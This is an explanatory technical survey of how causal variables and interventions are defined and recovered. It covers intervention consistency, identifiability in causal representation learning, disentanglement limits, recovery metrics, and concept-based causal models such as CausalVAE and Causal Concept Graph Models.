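Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish an action, which someone performs in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation on a model. They illustrate the difference with an imagined conversation between Sofia and Omar. Sofia believes A affects B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his action as an intervention on B only when the results match her prediction.

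To test a causal model, researchers need a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four requirements for such a rule, all of which sound reasonable:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a particular intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
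- If an action creates dependencies between variables that the graph rules out, it doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements is circular. If an action changes the data and counts as an intervention d, the last requirement ensures that its results are compatible with the graph. Some intervention b in the model must then reproduce those results exactly, if necessary by changing how every variable behaves. If b is added to the modeller's list, the action counts as b, because the results match, and still counts as d, because what an action counts as doesn't depend on the list. One action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must predict the same results as b, which are the results that occurred.

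An action therefore counts as d only if the model's prediction for d comes true. Every model that fits the passive observations then passes every experiment, including models with the arrows the wrong way round. To make experiments informative, researchers have to give up at least one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several ways to do this, of which these are the main three:

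| Rule | Requirement given up | What can refute the model |
|---|---|---|
| Count only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes | Matching results are enough | An action that behaves like a perfect intervention on some variables and an imperfect one on others |
| Count any action that changes a variable in the specified way as an intervention on that variable, whatever else it changes | One action never counts as two different interventions | An action that behaves like an intervention on several variables at once |
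| As in the row above, but count only the simplest such action | Both of the above | A wrong prediction for the simplest action |

Whether data can refute the total cholesterol model depends on which rule is used. Jørgensen and colleagues take the same made-up risk formula, add noise, and let LDL and HDL vary independently by equal amounts. In the passive data, each unit of total cholesterol goes with an average increase of 0.5 in heart disease. But a diet that raises only LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and heart disease by 2. Under either of the first two rules, this refutes the model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Under the circular rule, a defender of the model can say that the diet also intervened directly on heart disease. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that, under the second rule, no causal graph over total cholesterol and heart disease predicts the effects of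 all the diets, even if the arrow is reversed.

The first two rules can be too strict, because if enough actions are available, one of them will probably change several variables and refute even a sensible model. The third rule avoids some of these refutations. For example, if researchers pay people to smoke for a week and the participants also take up exercise, the result is weak evidence about the effect of smoking alone, which is a simpler change.

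But the third rule needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the causal model, and the choice of measure can determine the result. In another example, someone can go to one of three positions on the left. Two give a reward of 1, and the third, which is the nearest, gives a reward of −1. If the simplest way to "go left" is to pick a position at random, the reward is 1 two thirds of the time, but if it is to take the fewest steps, the reward is always −1.

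Causal abstraction defines high-level interventions in terms of low-level ones, so it needs a level at which it is already clear what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues say that most systems have no such level, but neural networks are an exception because setting an activation is unambiguous. Interventions become ambiguous again when researchers describe those activations, or the inputs, with words such as "wing colour".

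### Causes relative to the available actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, are more willing to use causal language for variables with ambiguous interventions. They point out that people talk about the effects of gross national product or consumer confidence although nobody has defined an intervention on either. In such cases, they doubt that researchers can find any valid consistency condition, however weak. They propose to start with a set of elementary actions and define the causal graph from them. With two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

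- It changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y.
- It leaves X alone but changes the relation between X and Y.

On this definition, the direction of an arrow can depend on the circumstances. An example is the relation between the total food a hutch of rabbits eats in a day and the amount eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while giving them an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

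The causal direction can also depend on who is intervening. Suppose X₁ affects Y₁, Y₂ affects X₂, and we observe only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the X average affects the Y average, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the opposite. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between such averages isn't a property of the system alone.

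This approach keeps everyday causal claims meaningful, but it moves the difficulty to choosing which actions count as elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think some actions are obviously more elementary than others; for example, moving a ball's starting point on a track is easier than making several coordinated changes to the apparatus. They leave open where the notion of complexity comes from in general.

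Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition, as they read it, requires at least one action for every variable. That would exclude a useful medical model in which doctors can change the treatment but nobody can change the confounder. Still, both approaches make causal claims depend on a decision about actions that the data can't settle.

### Sentiment and honesty

The same difficulty affects explanations of language models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the sentiment of a restaurant review affects the star rating a model predicts. To make a positive review negative, the researcher could replace "delicious" with "bland", insert "not", or rewrite the whole review sarcastically. These edits also change the review's length, vocabulary and tone, and the model may respond differently to each edit.

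Under the consistency condition, sentiment is a suitable variable only if all permitted edits that produce the same sentiment have the same effect on the rating. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the researcher must decide in advance which edits count. Otherwise, the researcher can always dismiss an edit with an unexpected result as having changed something besides sentiment. Under Janzing and Garrido Mejia's approach, the researcher could call sentiment a cause relative to a stated set of elementary edits, but adding another kind of edit might change the graph. All three positions are reasons to try several editing methods and report each result separately, since a single average would depend on the mix of edits, just as the effect of total cholesterol depends on the mix of diets.

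Honesty is hard to intervene on because changing it usually means retraining the model. Jørgensen and colleagues mention as methods reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. They note that researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. Two methods might raise a model's score on an honesty test equally, while one makes the model refuse more questions and the other makes it express more doubt. If users then trust one model more and the other less, "the effect of honesty on trust" has no single value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore say that a causal theory of a model's behaviour must specify, for example, how an intervention on honesty may affect the model's other attributes.

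## Why unlabelled data do not determine the causal variables

Even when suitable causal variables exist and interventions on them are unambiguous, nobody may have recorded them. A researcher with only photographs has to work out the variables from the photographs. The usual way to state this problem is

x = g(z)

Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover the latent causal variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), and often the causal graph among them, from many observations x, such as images. The mixing function g, which turns z into x, is also unknown.

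Unlabelled data can determine the causal variables only if the model is identifiable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of data. In one of the paper's examples, a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so however many tosses we see, we can't tell a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

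### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose that images of a square differ only in the square's size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. Measured in suitable units, these are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1, so their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones through an angle θ:

- u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ
- u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

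Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and a rotation preserves areas, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂. They are therefore independent standard Gaussians too. If we write the rotation as u = Rz and define a new mixing function g′(u) = g(R⁻¹u), then g′(u) = g(z) = x for every image. The two models therefore fit any collection of images equally well.

But the models describe different variables. If θ is 45 degrees, u₁ is proportional to size plus brightness, and raising u₁ while holding u₂ fixed makes the square both larger and brighter. The images give no reason to prefer z₁ to u₁, so they don't determine what "variable 1" means.

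If the mixing is linear and the variables are not Gaussian, this problem disappears. Two independent variables with uniform distributions fill a square evenly. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the new variables are dependent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be near zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to find the original variables, up to their order and scale.

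### The direction of an arrow

A similar ambiguity can affect the causal graph even when the variables are known. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Two causal models fit:

- x₁ affects x₂: x₂ := 0.6x₁ + e₂
- x₂ affects x₁: x₁ := 0.6x₂ + e₁

In each model the noise has variance 0.64 and is independent of the cause. The effect then has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance is 0.6. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so both models give the same data distribution. But intervening to set x₁ to 1 raises the average of x₂ to 0.6 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

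Non-Gaussian noise also helps identify the direction of causation. If x₁ affects x₂, then x₁ contains only its own noise term, while x₂ contains both. ICA can separate the noise terms, and the variable that contains only one of them is the cause. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how a method called LiNGAM extends this to larger linear graphs. LiNGAM assumes that the graph has no cycles and that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden confounders.

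### Nonlinear mixing

Cameras don't mix size, position and light linearly, and for general nonlinear mixing even non-Gaussian variables are not identifiable. The standard proof uses a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, and doctors use something very similar in growth charts. A child's height percentile for their age is

v = P(height < h | age = a)

At every age, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so v is independent of age. Age and v together also determine height. An algorithm that looks for independent components could therefore return age and height-for-age, but it could just as well return height and age-for-height, which are also independent and reproduce the data.

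Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. According to Hyvärinen's annotated list of *Publications*, the 1999 journal version also gives an identifiable model that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, without such restrictions, any observed variable could count as an independent component. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the construction behind these solutions produces independent components even if the true sources were dependent. This matters for causal representation learning, where the latent variables usually are dependent because some of them affect others.

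In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result about disentanglement, the goal of having each learned variable track one factor in the data. If two or more latent variables z are independent and have a joint density, then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though each component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. One such function converts each variable to a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians and converts them back.

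Any method that uses only x must therefore fail for at least one of two models that produce the same data. The theorem covers only independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to dependent ones. It implies that successful recovery depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, not that recovery always fails in practice.

### The 12,000-model experiment

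When Locatello and colleagues did this work, many researchers were trying to learn disentangled variables with variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The researchers added penalties meant to make each number track one factor. Locatello and colleagues tested six such methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, on six measures of disentanglement.

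The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which often made a run with a bad setting score higher than a run with a good one.

Without labels, they found no reliable way to pick out the good runs. They chose a method and penalty strength that had scored well with one random seed, then trained with another. On the same dataset and measure, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure was different too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled. The theorem applies equally to methods newer than these autoencoders.

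### How much recovery is enough

Exact recovery is usually impossible, so identifiability theorems specify what remains uncertain. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) define the main grades of identifiability. In these definitions, ẑ stands for the learned variables.

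| Recovered up to | Formula | Enough for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and elementwise rescaling | ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)), with each ψⱼ invertible | Telling which variable changed; testing independence between variables; adjusting for a confounder | Measuring average effects on a latent outcome in its own units |
| Blocks | Each group of learned variables is an invertible function of one group of true ones | Adjusting for a whole group of confounders | Separating the variables within a group |
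| A linear map | ẑ = Az + b, with A invertible | Predicting anything that is a linear function of the true variables | Reading or changing one true variable at a time |

In the first row, π is an unknown reordering, and ψⱼ may be a change of scale or a nonlinear function such as a cube. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the grade needed depends on the use. Adjusting for a confounder only requires knowing which cases share a value of it. Days with equal temperatures also have equal cubed temperatures, so adjusting for the cube works just as well. But if the latent variable is the outcome, the average effect on its cube doesn't give the average effect on the outcome.

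A linear map preserves all the information about the latent variables, but adjusting for all of them can still be a mistake. Some may lie on the path from treatment to outcome, and holding those fixed would hide part of the effect.

### Scoring a recovery

To measure recovery, researchers use data for which they know the true variables. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a different learned one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation:

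MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of a true variable's variance that the learned variables can predict. For both MCC and R², 1 is best. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the missing, extra or reversed arrows in the learned graph, so 0 is best. These scores are still standard; *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), for example, uses both MCC and R².

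All three can mislead. Suppose a network learns ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, so each learned variable mixes both true ones. If the true variables are independent and have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9 instead, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the network hasn't changed. R² is 1 in both cases because a linear formula can recover z exactly, so R² can't distinguish a linear mixture from separate variables. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a typical linear mixture approaches 1 as the true variables become more correlated.

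They also show that chance correlations can raise MCC when there are many learned variables and few samples. Their formula for the expected score of pure noise is roughly √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of learned variables and n the number of samples. With 4,096 variables and 200 samples, that is about 0.3. *CausalVerse* (2025), a set of simulated test environments, includes a version of MCC that keeps only the best-matching learned variables, but this doesn't remove the problem.

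MCC can also be too low. If a network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the two together determine the angle, but MCC compares the angle with only one of the two. In tests with two learned variables per factor, Joshi and colleagues got scores of about 0.85 even though the factors were fully recoverable.

R² can be high for a variable that the network hasn't learned, because causes predict their effects. Yao and colleagues trained a model to recover one confounder out of three causally related latent variables. It succeeded, with an R² of 0.998 for the confounder, but R² was also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. They then mixed the other two variables into the learned one. R² for the confounder was still 0.94, but adjusting for the corrupted variable gave a more biased estimate of a treatment effect.

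Yao and colleagues propose a different score, T-MEX. For each true variable, T-MEX tests whether the learned variable still depends on it when the other true variables are held fixed, then counts the results that differ from what the method was supposed to recover. The good model averaged 0.12 errors and the corrupted one averaged 2. Yao and colleagues also obtained an SHD of zero with variables that were still mixed together, so a correct-looking graph is not evidence that its variables are the right ones.

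### Assumptions in place of labels

Recovering the causal variables without labels requires some other restriction on the model. Li and colleagues list several, including sparse causal graphs, mixing functions in which separate groups of variables produce separate parts of an image, and distributions that change with a recorded context. Interventions can also help. Time series can help because components that are independent at every delay satisfy many more constraints than components that are independent only at a single moment. Sparse autoencoders rely on a looser preference for variables that are usually inactive.

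Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, need no labels, interventions or time series. Their main model has K latent variables that are each 0 or 1, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. One graph contains the arrows among the latent variables. A second, the measurement graph, shows which of them directly affect each observed variable, such as the answer to a test question. For measurement j,

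ηⱼ = βⱼ₀ + Σₖ βⱼₖzₖ

where the sum covers only the latent variables with an arrow to j. The model may also include interactions between them. The number ηⱼ then determines the distribution of the measurement, for example by setting the log-odds of a correct answer.

Binary variables rule out rotations, since a rotated variable would take values other than 0 and 1. Two binary variables have four joint states, and there are only 4! = 24 ways to relabel four states. Zhang and colleagues first prove that the data determine everything except these labels, then use further conditions to eliminate the harmful relabellings. Their conditions are, in outline:

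- Every combination of latent values has a positive probability, and the latent distribution is faithful to its graph.
- The type of distribution is known for each measurement, and different parameters give different distributions.
- ηⱼ is higher when all the latent variables affecting measurement j equal 1 than when any of them equals 0.
- Each latent variable can be assigned two measurements that it affects, without using any measurement twice, and it also affects at least one of those left over.
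- The set of measurements affected by one latent variable never contains the whole set affected by another.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose that every question requiring algebra also requires arithmetic. We could redefine "algebra" by swapping 0 and 1 only for students who lack arithmetic. Because the formula for each algebra question also includes arithmetic, an interaction term can undo the swap, and the new variable fits the answers just as well. Zhang and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind with four latent variables and 12 measurements. They do not require the condition for models without interactions.

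For two latent variables, the restrictions from the measurement graph reduce the 24 relabellings to eight, which reorder the variables or swap their 0s and 1s. The third condition rules out the swaps, leaving only the two orders. Apart from exceptional parameter values, the data therefore determine the latent variables' joint distribution and the measurement graph, up to the order of the latent variables. They determine the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence, so they cannot distinguish graphs with the same conditional independences, such as the chains z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and z₁ ← z₂ ← z₃.

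Their algorithm fits the model with a penalty that favours few arrows, draws artificial latent data from the fitted distribution and runs a causal discovery algorithm on them. They compared it with an earlier clustering-based method on simulated data with five latent variables. Its average SHD over both graphs was between 0.38 and 1.42 with 1,000 samples, depending on the latent graph, and 0 with 10,000. The earlier method's average was never below 21.

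Harder simulations had 13 latent variables, 39 measurements and 81 arrows in total. With 7,000 samples, the average SHD was about 1 for Gaussian measurements but 14 for yes-or-no ones, which carry less information. All these data came from models that satisfied the method's assumptions, including a stricter version of the measurement conditions, so the results don't show how the method performs when they fail.

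Zhang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 10,000 synthetic images of balls on a seesaw. Two balls on the right make it more likely that a ball on the left rises, which can reveal another ball behind it. The true graph is z₁ → z₃ ← z₂ and z₃ → z₄. No other graph has the same conditional independences, so the data could determine every arrow, and the algorithm recovered them all.

Zhang and colleagues made this task easier for the algorithm by specifying that there were four latent variables and reducing each image to a 16-by-16 grid of black and white cells. The balls also stayed in nearly the same places, so most cells depended on at most one latent variable. Photographs of birds would not have such a sparse measurement graph, because a wing does not occupy a fixed group of pixels.

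## Using labelled concepts as the causal variables

If people label the traits they care about, researchers no longer have to guess what the causal variables are. Someone looks at each photograph and records traits such as wing shape and throat colour. Researchers call these labelled traits concepts. The labels define each variable, but researchers still have to work out which variables affect which.

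Some methods use concepts to explain a network that already exists. Others train a new network with a separate internal variable for each concept.

### Adding the prediction to a table of traits

The method of Sani and colleagues starts with a trained network and a set of annotated images. It uses the network's predictions but not its weights, so an outside auditor could apply it to a commercial model. It has three steps:

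1. Run the network on every image and record its predictions, Ŷ.
2. Add the predictions as a new column in the table of annotated traits.
3. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the table, forbidding arrows from Ŷ to the traits.

Because annotations usually omit some traits that matter, Sani and colleagues use the FCI algorithm, which, unlike PC, allows for latent confounders. FCI removes connections in the same way as PC, then uses the pattern of independences to work out where the arrowheads go. The resulting partial ancestral graph (PAG) shows the features shared by all causal graphs that fit the data, including graphs with latent variables. A small circle at the end of a connection means that the end is an arrowhead in some of those graphs and a tail in others.

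| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trait → Ŷ | The trait affects the prediction |
| Trait ↔ Ŷ | The trait does not affect the prediction, but a latent variable affects both |
| Trait ∘→ Ŷ | The trait affects the prediction, or a latent variable affects both, or both are true |
| None | The trait and the prediction are independent given some of the other traits |

A trait with no connection to the prediction may still affect it through another trait.

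These meanings depend on the assumption that a fairly simple function of high-level traits approximates the network's output, although the annotations need not include all of those traits. The variables must also satisfy faithfulness, and no annotated trait may determine another.

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on simulated images containing some mixture of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Horizontal bars and circles each made a rectangle more likely. The network's task was to predict a yes-or-no behaviour Y that depended only on vertical bars (V) and circles (C):

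P(Y = 1) = σ(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The behaviour had a probability of 38% with neither shape, 78% with a circle, 88% with a vertical bar and 98% with both. After training on 5,000 images, the network predicted the behaviour correctly for 81% of new images, which is about the best possible score because the behaviour is partly random.

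The researchers then left circles out of the annotations to imitate an expert who overlooks an important trait. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction (∘→) and rectangles as sharing a latent cause with it (↔) rather than causing it. Both results are correct, and the latent cause is the omitted circle.

FCI can rule out rectangles as a cause of the prediction. Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be related to it even among images with the same vertical bars, and they were not. But rectangles and the prediction remained correlated whichever annotated traits FCI held fixed, so something outside the annotations had to affect both. No similar evidence ruled out a latent cause shared by vertical bars and the prediction, so FCI could identify vertical bars only as a possible cause.

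### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues then applied the method to two networks trained on real images.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Network's task | Sort into nine groups | Detect pneumonia |
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Annotated traits | 26 | 7 |
| Accuracy on test images | 87% | 75% |
| FCI runs | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) |

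FCI runs many statistical tests, and the graph can change if a few of them give different results. The researchers therefore ran FCI on many resampled versions of each dataset and counted how often each trait appeared as a cause or possible cause. In the bird study, most of the other traits had no stable connection to the prediction.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose control images whose radiology reports listed no findings, so no control image had any of the seven annotated traits, and every image with effusion was a pneumonia case. A network that recognised the pneumonia cases by some artefact, such as a difference between scanners, would also make predictions that correlate with effusion.

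Sani and colleagues compared their results with those of two common feature-importance methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single image, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both highlighted the bird's body or large areas of the lungs. Neither could distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, because the two traits occupy the same pixels. Much of the concept-based method's advantage here comes from the annotations, which LIME and SHAP didn't have. FCI itself contributes the ability to separate causes from traits that merely correlate with a missing cause, as it did with the rectangles.

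The graph is hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of the bird network's predictions. The best check would be to change one trait realistically and run the network again. Sani and colleagues describe two cases where people did something similar. In one, researchers compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting changed how likely a commercial network was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

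Another way to explain a fixed network is to train a second model to imitate it. *DiConStruct* (2024) does this with a model that produces a causal graph linking the concepts to the original network's score. On one image dataset and one tabular dataset, it matched the original's predictions more closely than other concept-based explainers did. But in *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2025), Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. A match on ordinary data can't rule out such differences, though tests that change the inputs or internal variables can reveal them. Dominici and colleagues instead build the concepts into the network that makes the predictions.

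### CausalVAE

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) puts a structural causal model inside a variational autoencoder so that users can change one concept and generate a picture of the result. One of its datasets shows a pendulum and a light, which together determine the position and length of a shadow. Unlike the method for explaining the bird network, CausalVAE is designed to learn the causal structure of the scene.

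An image passes through four stages:

1. An encoder turns the image into independent noise terms ε, one for each concept.
2. A causal layer combines them into concept variables z = Aᵀz + ε, or equivalently z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε. The entry Aⱼᵢ is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept i.
3. A mask layer recalculates each concept from its parents, zᵢ = gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z) + εᵢ. The product Aᵢ ∘ z multiplies each concept by the strength of its arrow to i, which sets everything except the parents to zero.
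4. A decoder turns the concepts back into an image.

A researcher intervenes on the light by fixing its value in both the mask layer's input and output. The shadow then changes because the mask layer calculates it from the light, but changing the shadow does not affect the light. One pass through the layer changes only a concept's direct effects, so the change would not reach a concept two arrows down the causal chain.

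The training loss is

L = −ELBO + αH(A) + βl_u + γl_m

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps each concept variable close to its label. The term l_u measures how badly A predicts the labels u from one another, and l_m measures how badly the mask layer reproduces the concept variables. The weights α, β and γ set the balance. H(A) penalises cycles:

H(A) = tr((I + cA∘A)ⁿ) − n

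Here n is the number of concepts and c is a positive constant. A∘A squares each entry of A, so no entry is negative. When we multiply out the power, the diagonal entries add up the strengths of all paths of up to n arrows that return to their starting point. If there are no such paths, the trace is n and the penalty is zero.

Learning the concepts and the graph together is difficult, so Yang and colleagues first learn A from the labels alone by minimising E‖u − Aᵀu‖² while ruling out cycles. This step is ordinary causal discovery on a table of labels.

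Another weakness of the objective is that the scale of the labels can determine the direction of an arrow. For two labels with mean 0, variances v₁ and v₂, and correlation ρ, the arrow 1 → 2 leaves an error of v₁ + (1 − ρ²)v₂, while 2 → 1 leaves v₂ + (1 − ρ²)v₁. The first error is smaller whenever v₁ is less than v₂, so the arrow always points to the label with the larger variance. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres could therefore reverse it. Yang and colleagues argue that the nonlinear mask layer and the non-Gaussian labels help to identify the true graph. Without the mask layer and non-Gaussian labels, their analysis identifies the graph only up to a class of linearly related graphs.

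They scored the learned variables with the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly each variable depends on its label (100 is best).

| Images | CausalVAE | Labels but no causal layer | Best method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 22.6 |
| Ball, water and a hole in a cup | 72.1 | 75.5 | 34.3 |
| Faces, labelled for smiling | 83.7 | 78.8 | 27.2 |
| Faces, labelled for beards | 92.3 | 89.8 | 23.5 |

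The labels account for nearly all of the improvement. The causal layer makes little difference to these scores, which is unsurprising because the scores don't measure the effects of interventions. Yang and colleagues show those effects in generated pictures. In the pictures of faces, changing the smile also changed the mouth, but opening the mouth didn't produce a smile.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

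A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an image and then predicts the final label from those concepts. If it gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it, which may change the label. But the model assumes that every concept directly causes the label and that the concepts are independent given the image. Correcting "smoking" in a model that sets insurance premiums would therefore leave its predictions about the person's health unchanged.

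Dominici and colleagues remove this restriction in their Causal Concept Graph Models (Causal CGMs). The final label becomes one more variable, and the model can learn arrows between any of them. For each variable i:

1. An encoder computes a latent vector uᵢ from the image.
2. The model makes a first prediction v′ᵢ from uᵢ alone.
3. It makes a second prediction vᵢ from uᵢ and the first predictions of i's parents.

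Keeping two copies of each variable lets the model learn all the arrows at once without going round in circles. After training, researchers can merge the copies into an ordinary graph. The loss has three parts:

L = E[−log p(v′ | u)] + λ₁E[−log p(v | do(v′ = labels), u)] + λ₂H(A)

The first part trains the first predictions. The second replaces them with the true labels before the model makes its second predictions, which trains the model to respond to corrected concepts. The third penalizes cycles, much as CausalVAE does.

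The model sets the initial strengths of the arrows from conditional entropies, which measure how uncertain one label remains when another is known. These entropies can differ between the two directions, which gives the model a starting point for choosing each arrow's direction. Training then adjusts the strengths, and the model drops any arrow weaker than a threshold. Dominici and colleagues also tested a version whose graph came from a separate causal discovery algorithm run on the labels.

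| Accuracy over all variables (%) | Checkmark (synthetic) | dSprites (simple shapes) | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Causal CGM | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |
| Causal CGM with a separately learned graph | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | Not run |

Causal CGMs were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks but responded better to corrections. On CelebA, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. The bottleneck models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain, because correcting one concept in a bottleneck model can't improve the prediction of another.

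The researchers also tested whether they could stop one variable from influencing another. They held the first variable's direct effects fixed, changed the variable itself and measured how much of its original influence remained. None remained in the Causal CGMs, compared with 98% to 100% in the bottleneck models. The architecture guarantees this result, because a change to a variable can reach the others only along the arrows. The guarantee is still useful for preventing a model from using, for example, a person's gender.

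The graph describes the model's reasoning and may be wrong about the world. In one example from CelebA, the model predicted that a person was wearing neither lipstick nor heavy makeup and was not attractive. Setting "wearing lipstick" to yes changed both of the other predictions. This shows something about the model's biases, but putting on lipstick doesn't cause anyone to wear heavy makeup. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) calls a model causally transparent if its user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure matches the world's, so a model can be transparent without being reliable.

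### Intervening on the scene

Acting on the world helps in learning its causal structure. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) study simulated scenes, such as a row of dominoes, where a learning system can set one variable and get an image of the result. The training images have a numerical label for every variable, but the causal graph is unknown. The researchers train a variational autoencoder on the images and labels, then freeze it.

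The encoder's readings may still be slightly off. If it reads a tilt of 20 degrees as 17, the system will have the wrong starting point when someone asks what happens at 20. To correct this, the system sets each variable in turn to a known value, checks that the variable reached it, and compares that value with the encoder's reading z. It then fits a calibration curve for each variable:

T(z) = gz + b + Σₗ wₗ tanh(z − κₗ), with g > Σₗ |wₗ|

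The κₗ are fixed, and the system learns g, b and the wₗ. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so the slope of T is at least g − Σₗ |wₗ|, which is positive. T is therefore strictly increasing and has an inverse, which the system needs in order to turn its predictions back into images.

With the calibration fixed, a version of the PC algorithm finds connections in the passively collected images and orients those it can. The system then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected connections and checks which of its neighbours change. If changing domino 1 moves domino 2, but changing domino 2 doesn't move domino 1, the arrow goes from 1 to 2. The system repeats this until it has oriented every connection or used up its budget.

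In a controlled test with three runs, Ding and colleagues found that the system recovered the true domino graph after 1,800 or 3,600 interventions. When they instead gave it the same number of extra passive images, six connections remained undirected. More passive images couldn't have helped, because independence tests can't distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs. Choosing the most informative variable to intervene on required no fewer interventions than intervening on each variable in turn.

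Ding and colleagues then compared the whole system with CausalVAE and with implicit latent causal models (ILCM), which learn from pairs of images taken before and after an intervention. Besides SHD, they report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a method ranks true arrows above false ones (1 is best).

| Task | SHD, Ding and colleagues | SHD, CausalVAE | SHD, ILCM | AUPRC, Ding and colleagues |
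|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, generated from equations | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.846 |
| Dominoes, physical simulation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.982 |
| Pick-and-place | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.862 |
| Balance | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.413 |
| Gears | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0.793 |
| Spring | 9 | 11 | 17 | 0.242 |
| Seesaw | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0.587 |
| CausalWorld (robot manipulation) | 4 | 11 | 16 | 0.276 |

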